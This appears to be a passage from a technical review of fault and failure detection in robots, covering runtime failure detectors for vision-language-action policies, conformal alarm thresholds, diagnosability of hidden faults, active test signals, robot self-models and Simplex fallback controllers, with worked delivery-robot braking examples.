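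In *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, Park, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that measured distance in the policy's internal activity. They used balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures a detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. Guessing gives 50%. The detector scored 67.0% on familiar tasks and 51.3% on new ones.

Training on failures has a different problem, because researchers usually record only whether the whole attempt succeeded. *SAFE* therefore labels every moment of a failed attempt as a failure, including the part before anything went wrong. Park and colleagues require only that the highest score in a failed attempt exceed the highest score in a successful one. They then find the sharpest rise in the failed attempt's score and train the detector to score the steps after it higher than the steps before. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues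 (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, use only the part of each failed attempt that comes before the failure begins. This should help the detector recognise an approaching failure instead of its aftermath.

### Reading actions and confidence

Some detectors use the movements the policy plans. The model π0, for example, plans 50 movements, carries out the first 5 and then makes a new plan. The old and new plans should roughly agree where they overlap. If the old plan moves the gripper left and the new one moves it right, the policy may be losing control. Very small movements can mean the robot is stuck.

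*FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) combines these two signals into a rough failure label for every moment. It uses these labels to train a detector that uses the policy's internal activity, then improves the detector with human labels for a small share of attempts. Performance is measured by ROC-AUC, the probability that the detector scores a failure higher than a success, where guessing gives 50%. On individual moments in new tasks, a detector trained only on the rough labels scored about 31% for π0, so it usually ranked failures below successes. The rough labels were misleading, probably because π0 often fails by repeating the same unsuccessful grasp, which produces steady, consistent plans. Human labels and a better choice of which attempts to label raised the score to 90.5%.

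*CalVLA* (Godwin, 2026) found that a simpler signal, the policy's own confidence, did not reveal failures. The policy, OpenVLA, gives a probability to each possible movement. In simulation, ranking attempts by this confidence gave a ROC-AUC of 45%, slightly worse than guessing. OpenVLA learned to imitate demonstrations, so it can be confident in a placing movement even after the robot has missed the object.

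Godwin then retrained the policy so that its confidence was higher in successful attempts than in failed ones. The same measure rose to 73%, but the average success rate fell from 58% to 55%. A small separate detector that left the policy unchanged reached 64%, but its difference from the retrained policy was not statistically clear. A separate detector seems safer, since it can't make the robot worse at its task.

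A detector can also estimate uncertainty by sampling several plans from the policy at once and measuring how much they differ, but this is slow. One such method, STAC, samples 256 plans per step and took 1.45 seconds per step in Xu and colleagues' tests, while their own detector took about 0.04 seconds.

### Conformal thresholds

A failure score is useful only with a threshold. Conformal prediction sets one from held-out successful attempts, whatever distribution the scores follow.

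Suppose a robot completes nine successful attempts that the detector did not train on. The highest scores during these attempts, in order, are 0.12, 0.15, 0.18, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.31, 0.38 and 0.52. The designers will accept a false alarm in 20% of successful attempts. With n attempts and an accepted rate α, the rule is to take the score at position

k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up if necessary. Here k is 10 × 0.8, or 8, so the threshold is the eighth score, 0.38.

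This works because, if the next successful attempt resembles the other nine, its score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions once it is added to the list. It exceeds 0.38 only if it ranks in the top two, which has a probability of 2 in 10.

This argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new attempt and the held-out ones were equally likely to come in any order. Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than a particular distribution, but any change in the robot's surroundings can violate it.

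Most of these detectors use a threshold that changes during the attempt, because scores naturally vary more at some stages than at others. Park and colleagues divide the held-out attempts into two groups. The first gives the average score μ and the typical spread σ at each step. In the second, they find how far each attempt rises above the average at its worst moment, measured in units of σ, and choose a multiple h that covers most of these values. The threshold at step t is then

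μ(t) + hσ(t)

If the average score while the robot reaches for an object is 0.20, the spread is 0.10 and h is 1.5, the threshold at that step is 0.35.

The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure that the detector detects any faults, so even a detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it.

The intended 20% false alarm rate is also an average over many possible sets of held-out attempts. With only nine attempts, the threshold from any one set could easily be too low or too high. Its true false alarm rate would be between about 4% and 43% in 90% of cases, and at or below 20% in only about 56% of cases.

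Stricter limits on false alarms require more data. With nine attempts, even a threshold at the highest score guarantees no better than 1 false alarm in 10, and a limit of 1% requires at least 99 attempts. In their tests on a physical robot, Park and colleagues had at most 12 held-out attempts per group of familiar tasks, so they could not have guaranteed a rate below about 8%. They averaged their results over limits of 15%, 20% and 25%. At the 20% limit, a robot that did 100 successful jobs a day could stop needlessly 20 times.

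### When new attempts differ from the old ones

Suppose the robot with the threshold of 0.38 moves to a kitchen where different lighting adds 0.20 to every score without affecting how well the robot works. If it repeated the nine successful attempts there, six would cross the threshold instead of one. The calculation behind the threshold was correct, but the new attempts are not exchangeable with the old ones.

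Xu and colleagues tested detectors on a physical robot with two Franka arms, in scenes that differed from its training. In one test, the robot had to fold a crumpled red towel that lay beside an unfamiliar blue spatula. In another, it had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with only white and grey ones. When the researchers kept the thresholds from familiar scenes, most of the detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every attempt, including the successful ones. New thresholds based on successful attempts in the changed scenes worked better, but a robot has no such attempts when it first meets a new situation. Xu and colleagues also note that many successes in the changed scenes were slow or jerky, so some of the alarms may have been reasonable.

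Designers can prepare for changes by causing some themselves. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, add distracting objects, change backgrounds and reword instructions, then use the resulting attempts both to train the detector and to set its thresholds. They compared their detector with *SAFE* on a Franka arm that faced new objects and tasks, clutter, changed lighting and different starting positions. SAFECAST was better with both policies they tested, but the results were uneven. They used the F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision and recall:

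| F1 score on the physical robot | Policy π0 | Policy π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every attempt | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| SAFECAST | 0.54 | 0.81 |

With π0, both detectors scored lower than a rule that always raises the alarm. That rule is useless in practice and scores well only because most attempts failed, but the comparison shows that SAFECAST is far from reliable with that policy. Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't restore the formal guarantee and may still do badly with changes unlike those they prepared for.

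Podolinsky and colleagues instead set their threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. It accepts a threshold only if held-out data shows, with 90% confidence, that the detector keeps false alarms below a set limit and catches a given share of failures before they begin. Checking the second target requires held-out failures as well as successes. If no threshold passes, the designers learn before deployment that the detector is not good enough. No threshold passed in 4 to 7 of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the targets.

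In the experiments where a threshold passed, it met both targets on every set of familiar tasks. On new tasks, it met the false alarm target in 40% to 86% of experiments. Ordinary conformal thresholds met their false alarm target in 57% to 71% of experiments on familiar tasks and at most 21% on new ones. The result on familiar tasks is about what the small example suggests for a guarantee that holds only on average. The drop on new tasks comes from the change of task, and no calculation on data from the familiar tasks could have prevented it.

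### How early the alarms come

Xu and colleagues report that their alarms usually came before a successful attempt would have finished. This is a weak standard, because such an alarm may still come long after the robot dropped the object. A more useful test compares the alarm time with the moment the failure began, which somebody has to identify from video.

Park and colleagues had the AI model GPT-5.2 do this for simulated attempts. With OpenVLA on new tasks, their alarms came on average 2% of the attempt's length before the failure began, while those from one version of the detector in *SAFE* came 27% after. In a one-minute attempt, that would be about one second early and 16 seconds late. But the averages include only failures the detectors caught, and early and late alarms can cancel out, so an average close to zero doesn't mean each alarm was on time. Ma and colleagues also report that,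 at their most accurate setting, alarms came before the average start of a failure.

Podolinsky and colleagues use a stricter measure, in which an alarm counts only if it comes no later than the start of the failure. Their score is the share of failures caught in time, averaged over all settings that give false alarms in up to 40% of successes. Guessing would score about 20% at most. On a large set of simulated tasks, their detector scored 68% for familiar skills and 39% for skills absent from its training, compared with 30% for the best version of the detector in *SAFE*. On a physical robot with a new task, their detector scored 26% and the *SAFE* detector 25%, both only slightly better than guessing. Warning of a failure before it begins is therefore still largely unsolved for new tasks on real robots, although detecting it afterwards works much better.

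### Tests without broken parts

None of these six studies damaged a physical robot or gave it a faulty part. The table lists each study's main result and the cause of the failures. The studies used different measures and tasks, so their results cannot be used to rank the detectors.

| Study | Physical tests | Main result | Cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SAFE* | Franka arm, 13 tasks | 78% ROC-AUC on new simulated tasks | Policy's own errors, such as missed grasps |
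| Xu and colleagues | Two Franka arms, 2 tasks | About 74% balanced accuracy on the physical robot | Hard tasks, changed scenes, a person pulling the towel |
| Rajaprakash and colleagues | Franka arm, mainly moving objects | F1 of 0.54 and 0.81 on the physical robot | Changed scenes, objects and instructions |
| Ma and colleagues | None | 66% to 90% ROC-AUC for single moments in new simulated tasks | Policy's own errors |
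| Park and colleagues | xArm 6, 8 tasks | 91% and 97% balanced accuracy on new physical tasks | Policy's own errors, with no outside disturbance |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | Robot arm, 8 tasks | 26% of failures caught in time on a new physical task, averaged over settings | Policy's own errors |

Two of these sets of results call for some caution. Park and colleagues' 91% and 97% come from tests on one new task at a time, such as stacking cubes or placing a carrot in a bowl, in the same laboratory as the training tasks. Xu and colleagues' 74% is based on the best of several detectors in each test, but a user would have to choose one in advance.

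In the test closest to a physical fault, Xu and colleagues moved a simulated robot's camera up by 10 cm in the middle of an attempt, as if something had knocked it. The thresholds from undisturbed attempts still worked well. This is encouraging for faults that change what a robot's cameras show, but the test covered only one kind of fault, in simulation.

Many defects do not affect the images at first. Suppose a motor in the arm weakens to 70% of its strength. The policy gets a new image every fraction of a second, so it can keep correcting the arm's position and finish the task a little more slowly. The policy's internal activity may look the same as in any other successful run. If the motor later gets so weak that the arm drops a cup, a detector that has learned what dropped objects look like will probably raise an alarm. By then the robot has failed, and the alarm does not identify the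 motor as the cause.

Physical faults are also much rarer than the failures in these tests, which changes what an alarm means. Podolinsky and colleagues give a formula for the probability that an alarm is correct:

pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Here p is the share of attempts that fail, β the share of failures that the detector catches and α the share of successes that cause a false alarm. Suppose β is 60% and α is 10%. If 40% of attempts fail, as in some of these experiments, 80% of alarms are correct. If the detector is looking for a physical fault that affects one attempt in a thousand, only 0.6% are correct. A detector that works well for robots that fail often could be almost useless for finding rare defects.

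A better approach for physical faults is to monitor the machine that the policy controls. Even when a neural network chooses the movements, the arm's motors and joints still follow ordinary equations, so the software that drives each joint can use those equations to calculate a residual. This residual would reveal the weak motor while the policy was still compensating for it, and it would work for tasks the policy had never attempted.

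## Faults that watching alone cannot reveal

A residual at each joint reveals a weak motor only while that motor is working. If the arm hangs still, a motor at 70% strength gives the same readings as a new one. A better detector would not help, because the readings contain no information about the fault.

### When a faulty machine looks healthy

Suppose that, under the same commands, a faulty machine produces every possible sequence of readings with the same probability as a healthy one. A monitor's alarm depends only on the commands and readings, so it is equally likely on both machines. A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy days will also raise an alarm on 1% of faulty days, however much data or computing power it has.

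Bollig calls a system diagnosable if, whenever a fault occurs, an observer eventually knows that it did. In one example, the observer sees the letter p at every step, with or without a fault, so the system is not diagnosable. In another, every fault eventually produces an r, which never appears in a healthy run, but any number of p's can come first. That system is diagnosable, but the delay has no limit. The delivery robot's worn brake is similar, because the robot will eventually brake, but nobody can say how far it will drive first.

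For linear systems, Varga (2017), in *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*, gives an exact condition. Without noise, the readings y are

y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f

where u stands for the commands, d for unknown disturbances and f for faults. The matrices G describe how each of these affects the readings over time. Fault number j is detectable if and only if

rank [G_d  G_fj] > rank G_d

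where G_fj is the column of G_f for that fault. The rank is the number of independent patterns a matrix can produce in the readings, so the fault has to add a pattern that the disturbances cannot produce.

A fault with no effect on the readings fails this test. Suppose the robot carries a cool box, T is the box's temperature above normal, and f is heat that leaks in through a broken seal:

v(k+1) = v(k) + 0.1u(k)

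T(k+1) = 0.99T(k) + f(k)

If the only sensor measures the speed v, the column for f is zero, and even a huge leak leaves every reading unchanged.

A fault can also fail the test because a disturbance has the same effect on the measurements. If the robot has only a speed sensor and the slope can change arbitrarily, both ranks are 1 and no fault is detectable. Subtracting the coasting residual from the braking residual avoids this only if the slope stays constant. A tilt sensor is a better solution because it measures the slope separately, which raises the rank on the left to 2. Varga (2019), in *Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, notes that the condition normally holds when there are more measurements than disturbances.

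Even a detectable fault may show only briefly, as when the robot's speed sensor suddenly starts to read 0.3 m/s too high. Varga calls a fault strongly detectable if its residual lasts as long as the fault does. This fault is not strongly detectable, because its residual fades while the sensor is still wrong. Parking the robot would expose the fault, since the sensor should then read zero.

Some faults change the matrix A, which describes how the system responds to its own state. According to *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020), such a change ΔA is detectable if C(λI − A)⁻¹ΔA is nonzero for at least one value of the frequency variable λ. The readings then differ for at least some starting states, but the machine might never be in one of them. For example, a dry bearing that slows the robot in proportion to its speed has no effect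 while the robot is parked.

The worn brake is detectable in principle, but only under some commands. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* measures this by taking the squared gap between the predictions for the true condition and for its closest rival, and dividing it by the variance of the random error. When the robot brakes with a command of u, the separation between a healthy brake and one at 70% is

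(0.1 × 0.3 × u)² / 0.05² = 0.36u²

| What the robot is doing | Average residual | Separation per step |
|---|---|---|
| Parked, coasting or speeding up | 0 m/s | 0 |
| Braking at −1 m/s² | 0.03 m/s | 0.36 |
| Braking at −2 m/s² | 0.06 m/s | 1.44 |

An hour of driving without braking gives the monitor 36,000 residuals and no evidence about the brake.

### How faults stay hidden

Backup equipment is the most worrying kind of unused part. A spare brake or parking lock may sit idle for months, and the robot needs it just after something else has failed. Partial use can also hide a fault. If a stretched cable limits braking to 1.4 m/s², every gentle stop at 1 m/s² still works perfectly.

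Feedback hides a fault by correcting its effects, as it did with the small aircraft's stuck rudder. When the robot's brake pad drags, the controller adds drive until the speed returns to normal, so only a monitor that also uses the commands can detect the drag. Good control also keeps a machine's movements small and steady, which gives any monitor less information. In *SMAC–FDI*, Ducard (2015) describes fault detection as difficult in straight, level flight at constant speed for this reason.

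Adaptive models can absorb slow wear, as the robot's monthly retrained detector did. A fixed limit on the learned brake strength would solve this. Suppose that after every stop, the robot moves its estimate 5% of the way towards the latest measurement, and the brake loses 0.4 percentage points of strength per stop. The gap between the estimate and the lower measurements then grows until it levels off at 0.4/0.05, or 8 points. With a limit of 95% on the estimate, the alarm would come while the real strength was still 89%, before the gap reached 8 points. *Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* leaves gradually developing faults to future work.

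Random noise hides small faults only for a while, because it averages out over many readings. Detecting a fault one tenth the size takes about 100 times as many readings. Errors in the model do not average out, so they set a firmer limit. Ducard shows that a fault is certain to be detected only if it is more than twice the largest model error, because the threshold has to be above anything the error can cause alone, and the error may also cancel part of the fault's effect.

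For the robot, an unknown slope can change the deceleration by up to 0.6 m/s² either way, so the brake must lose more than 1.2 m/s², or 60% of its strength, before an alarm is certain. The set-based test caught a brake at 50% strength on level ground, but it could miss the same brake on an uphill slope.

Finally, one cause can affect both sides of a comparison, so the errors cancel. Suppose the robot checks its wheel sensor against a second one, and both depend on the same voltage reference. If the reference drifts and both sensors read 0.3 m/s too low, they still agree, whatever the robot does. To detect the drift, the designers need a measurement that does not depend on that reference.

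### Choosing a command that separates the possibilities

An active test, which is a command issued to reveal a fault, can expose most of the other hidden faults. The choice of command affects how quickly the fault is exposed. *Joint Observer Gain and Input Design for Asymptotic Active Fault Diagnosis* (2024) compares 196 constant inputs on the same simulated fault. Some exposed it in a single step, while others needed at least 42.

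A stronger command does not always make a fault easier to detect. *Plug-and-play fault diagnosis and control-reconfiguration* (2014) points out that commands affect both sides of the detection condition. Very hard braking, for instance, makes a weak brake more obvious, but it can also make the wheels slip, so designers must allow for larger errors in a healthy robot.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* describes a way to choose commands automatically. Designers list the possible conditions, such as a healthy brake, a worn brake and a faulty wheel sensor. At each step, the software predicts the next reading under each condition and picks the command that gives the largest geometric mean of the separations between pairs of predictions. An ordinary average could favour a command that leaves two conditions indistinguishable. For example, a command with separations of 9,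 9 and 0 has an average of 6, while one with separations of 2, 2 and 2 has a lower average but distinguishes all three conditions. Their geometric means are 0 and 2, so the software picks the second command. Designers control the risk by limiting which commands the software may use.

In simulations of a satellite orbiting Mars, the software had to detect whether the satellite had lost turning force about one of its three axes. With the commands that normally keep the satellite pointing the right way, the software failed more than 45% of the time, even with a long window of data. With commands chosen to reveal the fault, failures fell quickly as the window grew, though less quickly when the software could use only half the available force. In one trial that the paper shows in detail, the test commands were so small and brief that the satellite turned much as it would have without them.

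### A two-second test of the brake

The delivery robot could test its brake at the start of each shift, on open ground with nobody nearby. From 2 m/s, it would coast for one second and then command full braking for one second. Again, comparing how much it slows in each second cancels the effect of a constant slope.

Each second gives ten residuals. With a healthy brake on level ground, both averages should be near zero. With the worn brake, the braking average should be 0.06 m/s higher than the coasting average. The random error in this difference is

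0.05 × √(1/10 + 1/10) = 0.022 m/s

If the robot raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 0.03 m/s, it will miss the worn brake in about 9% of tests and give a false alarm in about 9% of tests with a healthy brake. Averaging four tests halves the random error and reduces both rates to about 0.4%. The four tests take eight seconds, plus a little time to speed up again between them.

The robot could instead brake at −1 m/s² for the full two seconds. On level ground, this would distinguish the two brakes equally well, because although each residual is half as large, the monitor averages 20 of them without subtracting anything. But a downhill slope of less than two degrees would look exactly like the worn brake, and the test would miss the stretched cable that limits braking to 1.4 m/s².

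With the worn brake, the robot travels 2.0 m while coasting and 1.43 m while stopping, so it needs about 3.4 m of ground, and much more if the brake has failed completely. Starting at 1 m/s would be safer, but a healthy robot would then stop after half a second and give only half as many braking residuals. The full-speed test still seems worthwhile where there is enough room. In the collision with the pallet, the evidence became convincing only around the moment of impact. A test that morning would probably have exposed the worn brake with nothing in the way.

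### Testing for a fault that nobody has described

The brake test was easy to design because the fault was known. For a fault that nobody has described, designers can predict only the healthy response, so they cannot calculate which command would best distinguish a faulty response from a healthy one.

*Bayesian Diagnosability and Active Fault Identification* addresses part of this problem with software that rejects any listed condition that fits the readings too badly and names a condition only if its probability exceeds 95%. In simulations of two connected water tanks, the true fault was missing from the list 20% of the time. Without the rejection step and a related safeguard, the failure rate settled at 20%, because the software eventually named a listed fault whenever the true one was missing. With both safeguards and test commands, failures fell almost to zero as the window of readings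 grew.

However, the paper's guarantee for unlisted faults assumes that they visibly affect the readings under the commands given. The software chooses commands that distinguish between the *listed* conditions, and an unlisted fault may have no visible effect on the readings under those commands.

A partial solution is to have the robot move each actuator through its full range and change what each sensor measures by a known amount. Pilots do a similar check before take-off when they move the controls as far as they will go. This test needs only a model of the healthy machine, and it can reveal a defect in any single part, whatever the cause, as long as the defect is large enough to stand out from the noise.

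Testing is much less effective for faults that appear only in combinations. A robot with ten actuators needs ten individual tests, but there are 45 pairs, and trying each pair at three settings per actuator takes 405 tests. Even those would miss a brake that fades only after several hard stops. Designers also cannot fully test a part that works only once, such as an airbag. Tests can also cause damage, since a cracked part that would have survived a gentle trip home may break under full load.

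### A test signal on an aircraft

Ducard tried active testing in a simulation of a small unmanned aircraft flying straight and level at 30 m/s. The aircraft had two ailerons, two elevators and a rudder, each with its own actuator. These surfaces stuck one at a time at an angle of 1 or 2 degrees for 30 seconds. The monitor's model also underestimated the turning forces by 25%.

An ordinary residual, based on how fast the aircraft was turning, raised the alarm within one second. But it could not easily show which elevator had failed, because both have the same effect on the aircraft. The software therefore added a wave to the command of one suspected actuator at a time, moving that actuator 2 degrees either way once a second.

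If the actuator works, the aircraft wobbles and the autopilot issues commands to counteract the wobble. The software shifts the test wave in time to line up with those commands, then adds the two together, and they almost cancel. If the actuator is stuck, the aircraft does not wobble, so the autopilot does not respond and the test wave remains. Its average size is then 2 × 2/π, or about 1.3 degrees, well above the limit of about 0.6 degrees at which the software declares a failure. Feedback normally hides faults, but this test uses the autopilot's response to detect them. The software identified each stuck surface within about four seconds.

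Strong gusts, up to a quarter of the aircraft's speed, sometimes masked the test wave. The software then identified the left elevator as faulty when the right one had failed. Its diagnosis was also briefly wrong at two other points, but it always identified the correct group of surfaces.

In this design, the test waves begin only after the residual has triggered an alarm, so they help isolate a fault that is already visible. To find hidden faults, the aircraft would have to run the waves on a schedule, which would cause some extra wobbling.

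### Robots that learn models of their own bodies

Test movements can also give a robot a model of its own body. The best-known early example is a four-legged robot that Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson described in *Resilient Machines* (2006). It had eight motorised joints and inferred how its parts fitted together from two sensors that measured its tilt.

The robot began with a random movement and recorded how its body tilted. Its software then generated 15 candidate models of the body to explain the readings, and searched for the movement for which their predictions differed most. The robot made that movement, and the software used the result to improve the models. After 16 movements, the software used the best model to work out how to walk. When the researchers removed the lower part of one leg, the software used the same process to detect that the leg was shorter and find a new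 way of walking.

Over 30 experiments with each method, choosing movements by disagreement between the candidates found the correct body structure more often than choosing them at random, with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computing. Disagreement also gave some indication of how wrong the candidates were, but the correlation was only 0.425, so a robot could not treat agreement as proof that they were correct. After the damage, the software could change only the sizes of the limbs in its model, not how they were connected, so the candidates could represent a broken leg but not a loose joint.

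Later robots used cameras. *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies* (2021) describes a model that predicts the space a robot occupies from the angles of its joints, and uses it to detect and identify damage such as a broken motor. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) say that system needed five carefully calibrated depth cameras, while theirs used one ordinary camera. Their robot arm learned a model of its shape from about 10,000 images of its own movements. When they replaced one of its links with a bent one, the camera images no longer matched the model's predictions, and retraining on new images corrected the model.

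A camera adds its own sources of error. Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025), in *Robust Visual Embodiment*, found that blur, image noise and cluttered backgrounds made such models less accurate and interfered with recovery from damage. Cleaning up the images restored most of the performance. The robot also has to identify which body in the picture is its own. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that does this by issuing commands and finding the body that moves as commanded.

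In *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots*, Farghdani, Patel and Chhabra (2025) avoided special test movements. They had a damaged six-legged robot keep its normal walk because random movements might damage it further. Their software compared the body's motion with simulations of robots missing different parts. It identified the damaged legs correctly in 16 of 18 tests, taking a little under ten minutes each time. It was much less reliable at estimating how much of a leg was missing, partly because a damaged leg often no longer touched the ground and so hardly affected the body's motion. Such a leg was effectively unused during the walk, and a movement that pressed each leg against the ground might have provided the missing evidence.

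Newer self-models adapt much faster. In *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026), Avtges, Ketchum and colleagues built a soft robot wrist from flexible plastic lattices. After they cut, melted or glued parts of the lattice, its self-model took less than a minute to relearn how the wrist's shape related to the forces on it, using a known force or weight as a reference. This reduced the error in its force predictions by up to 90%.

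The method treats damage and repair the same way, which is convenient for control but can hide faults. Avtges and colleagues assume that an actuator stops working after more than three cuts or burns. A wrist that adapts well to the first three could give its operator little warning before the fourth, unless the software also counts the cuts and burns or compares the current model with the original.

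## What the controller does after an alarm

An alarm makes a machine safer only if the machine can still reduce the danger. The right response depends on which parts still work and how much time is left to act. After an unmodelled fault, the controller may have no reliable information about either.

### Choosing a response

| Response | What must still work | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The brakes, and a safe place to stand still | The robot stops in the middle of a road |
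| Enter a safe mode | Basic power, control and communication | The danger is only seconds away |
| Hand over to a fallback controller | Every sensor and actuator the fallback uses | The fault affects the fallback too |
| Redistribute work among healthy actuators | Other actuators with strength to spare | The software blames the wrong actuator |
| Adapt the model | Enough readings to learn the new behaviour | The machine crashes before the model has adapted |
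| Call a person | A communication link, and time to understand the problem | Help comes after the accident |

A machine can use several of these responses in turn. The delivery robot might slow down at once, pull over to the kerb and then call its operator. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* advises against continuing a high-risk task unchanged just because the diagnosis is uncertain. It also lists milder measures, such as restricting the work area or disabling skills that depend on a doubtful sensor.

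Slowing down is a good first response for a ground vehicle with an unknown fault. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, even if the fault has weakened the brakes. The controller can slow the vehicle before anyone identifies the fault, and a false alarm usually causes only a short delay.

Calling a person works better for problems that develop slowly. The second Qantas crew reacted in time because Airbus had already told pilots what to do. An operator facing a fault that nobody has described would have to work out the response.

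### The Simplex arrangement

The best-known way to organise a fallback is the Simplex architecture, which *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) credits Lui Sha, one of its co-authors, with pioneering. A capable controller, which may be an unverified neural network, normally runs the machine, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified serves as the fallback. A decision module monitors the machine and switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* builds its run-time protection for learning-based vehicles and drones on this arrangement.

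The switch must happen while the fallback can still keep the machine safe. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the usual check. In every control cycle, the decision module computes whether the machine would remain safe if the capable controller ran for one more cycle and the fallback then took over. If so, the capable controller keeps control. Otherwise, the fallback takes over immediately.

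Suppose the delivery robot is now allowed to travel at 3 m/s, and its fallback brakes as hard as it can. A healthy brake needs 2.25 m to stop the robot from that speed. If the capable controller holds the robot's speed for another tenth of a second, the robot will cover 0.3 m before the fallback can act. The decision module can therefore allow this only while the nearest obstacle is at least 2.55 m away.

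For most machines, the set of states from which the fallback can recover is much harder to calculate. The switch may come too late if the designers overestimate this set, and the fallback takes over unnecessarily if they underestimate it. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) address this problem with a wheeled robot of the kind that might deliver parcels. They calculate recoverable regions in advance for different conditions, and their software selects from these as the robot drives. They also provide several fallback controllers, because one may be able to recover from a state that another cannot. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds per decision on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, so the check need not cause much delay.

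### When the fallback needs the broken part

The main difficulty is that engineers verified the fallback against a model too. With the worn brake, the robot needs 3.21 m to stop from 3 m/s, so the decision module should switch to the fallback 3.51 m from the obstacle. It uses the figures for a healthy brake, however, and switches at 2.55 m. The fallback then brakes as designed, but the robot still hits the obstacle at about 1.4 m/s.

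This problem affects the usual design. In the version that *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes, the safety monitor predicts the machine's future state with a nominal model, so any error in that model affects the decision to switch. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* states that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the capable controller. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025) similarly says that the design's protection is mainly in the control software and firmware, and that degraded actuators require adaptive logic.

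*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) extended the arrangement to physical damage. Its fallback estimates the forces missing from the model and partly cancels them. The fallback's safe region is smaller than the ideal one, to leave room for the remaining error. The decision module switches to the fallback if these forces exceed a limit or if the machine is about to leave the safe region.

They tested the first of these rules on a simulated aircraft by roughly tripling the unexplained forces. In 5,000 runs, the rule detected 99.9% of the faults within 0.2 seconds. It missed a fault that oscillated 150 times a second, because the monitor filters out rapid changes. The second rule would catch such a fault, but only once the aircraft reached the edge of the safe region.

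The guarantee for RSimplex requires known limits on the size of the damage and a minimum time between faults. It also assumes that no sensor or actuator fails, and that the effect of damage depends only on the machine's state and on time, not on the command. The guarantee therefore does not cover a worn brake, because the braking force lost is proportional to the command. RSimplex handles a wider range of faults than the original design, but its designers still have to set a limit on the size of damage that has not been modelled.

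### Fallbacks with fewer shared parts and assumptions

Some versions of Simplex run the fallback and the decision module on separate, dedicated hardware, as *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) notes. The fallback then keeps running if the main computer crashes. The paper's own design uses fallback controllers that keep a machine safe through a complete restart of its computer. A restart can clear corrupted data, but it can't repair a worn brake.

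Separate hardware gives little protection if both computers run the same faulty program, as the Qantas flight computers did. According to *GURU* (2026), software faults shared by every identical copy are the dominant common-cause concern in digital control systems at nuclear plants, and the established defence is to use different designs. Bansal and colleagues apply this idea to self-driving cars. Their safety layer finds obstacles by analysing the geometry of laser scans instead of using a neural network. Engineers can prove that it detects any obstacle above a certain height, which depends on the distance, but only under stated conditions and if the car keeps below a certain speed.

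The delivery robot could have a second brake that a spring applies whenever the power is cut. This brake would need no software, electricity or speed reading to engage, so few faults could disable both brakes. Both would still rely on the tyres gripping the pavement, so wet leaves could make them useless. The second brake would also need regular test stops.

Verifying the fallback for a weaker brake also helps, but it makes the fallback take over sooner. If the designers allow for a brake at 50% strength, the fallback needs 4.5 m to stop from 3 m/s, and the decision module must switch when an obstacle is 4.8 m away. On a busy pavement, the fallback would then be in control much of the time.

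### The robot's time budget

Suppose the robot is travelling at 3 m/s when an obstacle appears 3 m ahead, and the robot immediately brakes as hard as it can. A healthy brake would stop it in 2.25 m. The worn brake needs about 3.2 m, so the robot reaches the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds, still moving at 0.8 m/s.

If we ignore noise, the two CUSUM tests from earlier raise the alarm after 0.9 and 1.7 seconds. The slower alarm comes after the collision. At the time of the faster one, the robot has slowed to 1.74 m/s and has about 0.87 m left. To stop in that distance, it needs a deceleration of at least

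1.74² / (2 × 0.867) ≈ 1.75 m/s²

The worn brake provides only 1.4 m/s² of deceleration, so even with the faster alarm, a second brake must add at least 0.35 m/s² to prevent the collision.

The second brake also takes time to engage:

| Second brake takes effect at | Distance left | Speed | Total deceleration needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 s | 0.87 m | 1.74 m/s | 1.75 m/s² |
| 1.1 s | 0.55 m | 1.46 m/s | 1.95 m/s² |
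| 1.3 s | 0.28 m | 1.18 m/s | 2.46 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 0.08 m | 0.90 m/s | 5.4 m/s² |

If the two brakes together provide 2 m/s², the second one must be working by 1.13 seconds. That leaves 0.23 seconds after the alarm for the software to react and the brake to engage. Designers should therefore limit the total time for detection and response, because fast detection is not enough if the brake engages too slowly.

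The robot could also apply both brakes in every emergency stop, without waiting for an alarm. This would wear the second brake faster but remove the detection delay. Engineers call this passive fault tolerance because the design copes with the fault without detecting it, whereas active fault tolerance detects the fault and then changes the control. Finding the fault earlier would be better still. If a test stop that morning had exposed the worn brake, a speed limit of 2.8 m/s would have been enough, since the worn brake stops the robot from that speed in 2.8 m.

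### Machines that cannot simply stop

An aeroplane has to keep flying until it can land. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that stopping can also be dangerous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a person or holding something hot. Such a robot may first have to find stable support or put down its load.

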